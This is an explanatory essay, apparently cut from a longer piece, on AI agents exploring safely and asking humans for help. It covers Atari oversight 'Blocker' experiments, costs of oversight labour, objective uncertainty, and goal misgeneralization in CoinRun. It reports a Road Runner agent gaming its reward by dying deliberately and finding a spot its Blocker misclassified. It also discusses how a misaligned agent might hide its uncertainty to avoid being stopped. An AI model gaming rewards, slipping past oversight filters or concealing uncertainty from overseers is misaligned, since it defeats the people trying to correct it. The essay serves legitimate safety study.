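| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
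| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received large penalties but were free to act caused far fewer, though they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its chance of choosing a catastrophic action was sometimes one in a billion and sometimes 30%. The Pong Blocker worked equally well on agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

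Road Runner was harder because the agent could raise its score by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying on purpose. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to classify such an unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate twentyfold but not to zero.

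Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. A more careful agent makes the job longer because the overseer has to wait for it to attempt enough catastrophes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it made about 100,000 observations for each attempt, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate was at least a year. The agents and networks of 2017 learned slowly by today's standards, so these totals are out of date, but rare dangers still take a long time to observe.

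### The limits of asking

Asking only when necessary takes much less of a person's time than watching constantly, but it can still take too much. Suppose each robot asks 20 questions in an eight-hour shift and each question takes the caretaker three minutes to answer. Eight robots would then fill the caretaker's whole shift. Plaut accepts that asking becomes impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but argues that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy agents that people cannot even partly supervise. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between acting alone and calling an expert as a learning problem in its own right, because an expert's time is often costly.

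More informative answers can also reduce the number of questions. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers explain why an action is catastrophic instead of only blocking it. A cleaning robot told not to put water on concentrated acid can avoid mopping every puddle it can identify as acid, not just the one the overseer blocked.

An agent must also notice that it needs help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. The leading models scored 75% to 89% when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was ambiguous. The paper reports that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

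Mentors make mistakes too. With the earlier figures for the spill, asking someone who is always right is worth 9 points, minus whatever the designers deduct for that person's time. A perfect drop test is worth 7.5, so asking is better if the deduction is less than 1.5 points. If the person mistakes a fraction e of reactive liquids for harmless ones, the value of asking falls to 9 − 100e before the deduction. With one mistake in 20, asking is worth only 4 points, and with more than 9 in 100, the robot would do better to cordon off the puddle without asking.

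It also matters whether the robot asks for permission or for a demonstration. Cohen and colleagues point out that mentors may avoid some very dangerous actions only because those actions are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger beforehand. A caretaker who always mops with plain water has never mixed drain cleaner with the robot's detergent. If the robot asks permission to mix them, the caretaker may see nothing wrong and say yes. If it asks the caretaker to show it what to do, it will copy the safe practice of mopping with plain water. This favours Kosoy's rule of doing only what the advisor might do, though the rule also stops the robot from trying new actions that are safe. Where the mentor does recognise dangerous actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues consider blocking those actions better than their own method, because it interferes less with an agent that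 is otherwise doing well.

All three guarantees assume that the mentor acts at once, within the same step. A real caretaker may take ten minutes to arrive, while a reaction can start in seconds. Plaut therefore wants the agent to act cautiously until help comes, by doing nothing or following a safe fallback policy. Saunders and colleagues mention that in some environments the agent can hold back an unfamiliar action until a person has judged it. A cleaning robot could do this with most puddles by cordoning off the area, sending a photograph and cleaning another corridor in the meantime. But it has to ask before it starts mopping, because stopping halfway can do harm.

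### When the robot doesn't know what people want

Suppose the caretaker confirms that the puddle is water. The robot now knows that mopping is safe, but it may still be wrong to mop. An insurer may want to see where the leak reached, or an engineer may have poured the water to time how fast a new floor coating dries. The robot can't discover such reasons with a drop test or a gas sensor.

More training doesn't necessarily help. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose work surface never had a vase on it during training. When a vase appears, the robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. The designers could add vases to the training, but they can't anticipate every object.

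The robot can weigh this kind of doubt in the same way as doubt about chemistry. Suppose somebody wants to keep 2% of harmless puddles, and mopping up one of those loses 1,000 points. Mopping without asking is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 points on average, and asking first is worth 9.8 points minus the value of the person's time. But the robot will only do this calculation if it treats its goal as uncertain. If its reward is 10 points for a clean floor, it will always value mopping at 10 points and gain nothing by asking, because no answer could change its decision.

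Hubinger distinguished exploring to get better at pursuing the current goal (capability exploration) from exploring to find out whether that goal is correct (objective exploration). He used the example of a model that is supposed to reach the end of a maze but has learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, with the arrow somewhere else, the model has good reason to explore to find the arrow, but no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one its designers wanted. Exploration can therefore make things worse, because the model becomes better at finding its way around while still pursuing the wrong goal.

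Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore the objective too. It would value information about what people want for the same reason that it values information about the world. Exploring objectives properly requires a well-specified set of possible objectives with a probability for each, Shah said, just as exploring the world properly requires prior beliefs about it. Hubinger objected that it was not obvious how to build such an agent, how to verify that one had been built, or what the probabilities should be.

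Even an agent that is appropriately uncertain about its objective can do harm by experimenting to learn what the objective is. The robot could find out whether anyone wanted the puddle by mopping it up and waiting for complaints, but asking first would get the same information while the puddle is still there.

### The moved coin

Researchers studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game where the agent jumps over walls and gaps and avoids monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, and by the end the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin to a random place, the agent often jumps over it and runs to the right-hand wall. It still plays skilfully, but it has learned to reach the wall instead of the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

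Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would solve the problem. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, played the part of the mentor. The researchers compared several rules for requesting help on 1,000 levels each:

- Five rules used the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. One, for example, requested help when even the most likely action had a low probability.
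- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector that learns what normal inputs look like. One version examined the image on the screen, and the other examined the agent's internal representation of it.
- A baseline requested help at random, with the same probability at every step.

The thresholds came from ordinary training levels, so none of the rules used information about the moved coin. All of them did better than no help, but the five based on action probabilities mostly triggered requests after the agent had reached the wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Random requests worked much better than those five rules and about as well as the novelty detectors, probably because they often came before the agent made its mistake.

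To find out what the detectors were missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the moved-coin levels, which would not be possible in practice. The rule given the screen image triggered help requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule given only the agent's internal representation triggered them less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin. The agent had never needed to detect the coin in training, because running to the right had always been enough.

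Plaut reports later results from the same group, using a setup in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best rules for asking were simple. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance at each step. Novelty detectors and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control.

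The random rule works because the requests fall mainly on levels where the agent is failing. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of asking for help at each step. The probability that it has asked is about 39% if it collects the coin after 50 steps, but about 95% if it is still wandering after 300. Plaut compares this to a worker who decides to get help after spending a long time on a task without solving it.

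This was harder than the usual test for detectors, in which inputs look clearly different from the training data. Here, only a small yellow object had moved. The office puddle is similar because water that an engineer wants left alone looks like any other water. The only visible clue might be a strip of tape on the floor, and a robot that never needed to notice tape in training may ignore it.

Plaut calls all these methods moderately successful at best. He also points out that the random rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would often arrive too late. A robot that mops for several minutes before asking has the same problem, since it may already have wiped up the evidence.

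### An agent that doesn't want to ask

A possible objection is that all this assumes a cooperative agent. An agent with the wrong goal might realise that the mentor would stop it, and so hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably do this. He replies that asking for help is meant to be part of the training that aligns the agent, which may continue after deployment, and not a way to catch a misaligned agent once it is deployed. If designers make the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has an incentive to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective.

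Plaut's example is the agent from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. It never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has no separate goal to protect. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had already learned a definite and mistaken goal in ordinary training before the researchers added a rule for requesting help. Plaut's answer is therefore convincing for agents that designers build to be uncertain from the start, but it leaves open Hubinger's practical questions about agents that come out of ordinary training, including how anyone could verify that such an agent is uncertain about its goal.

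Designers can also avoid relying on the agent to ask. A separate program could stop the robot at any puddle surrounded by tape and call the caretaker, whatever the robot's own policy would do. Designers would still need to test this program against an agent that earns more reward by getting around it. The Road Runner agent found the gap in its Blocker through random exploration, without any plan to deceive, and kept using it because dying there earned more points.
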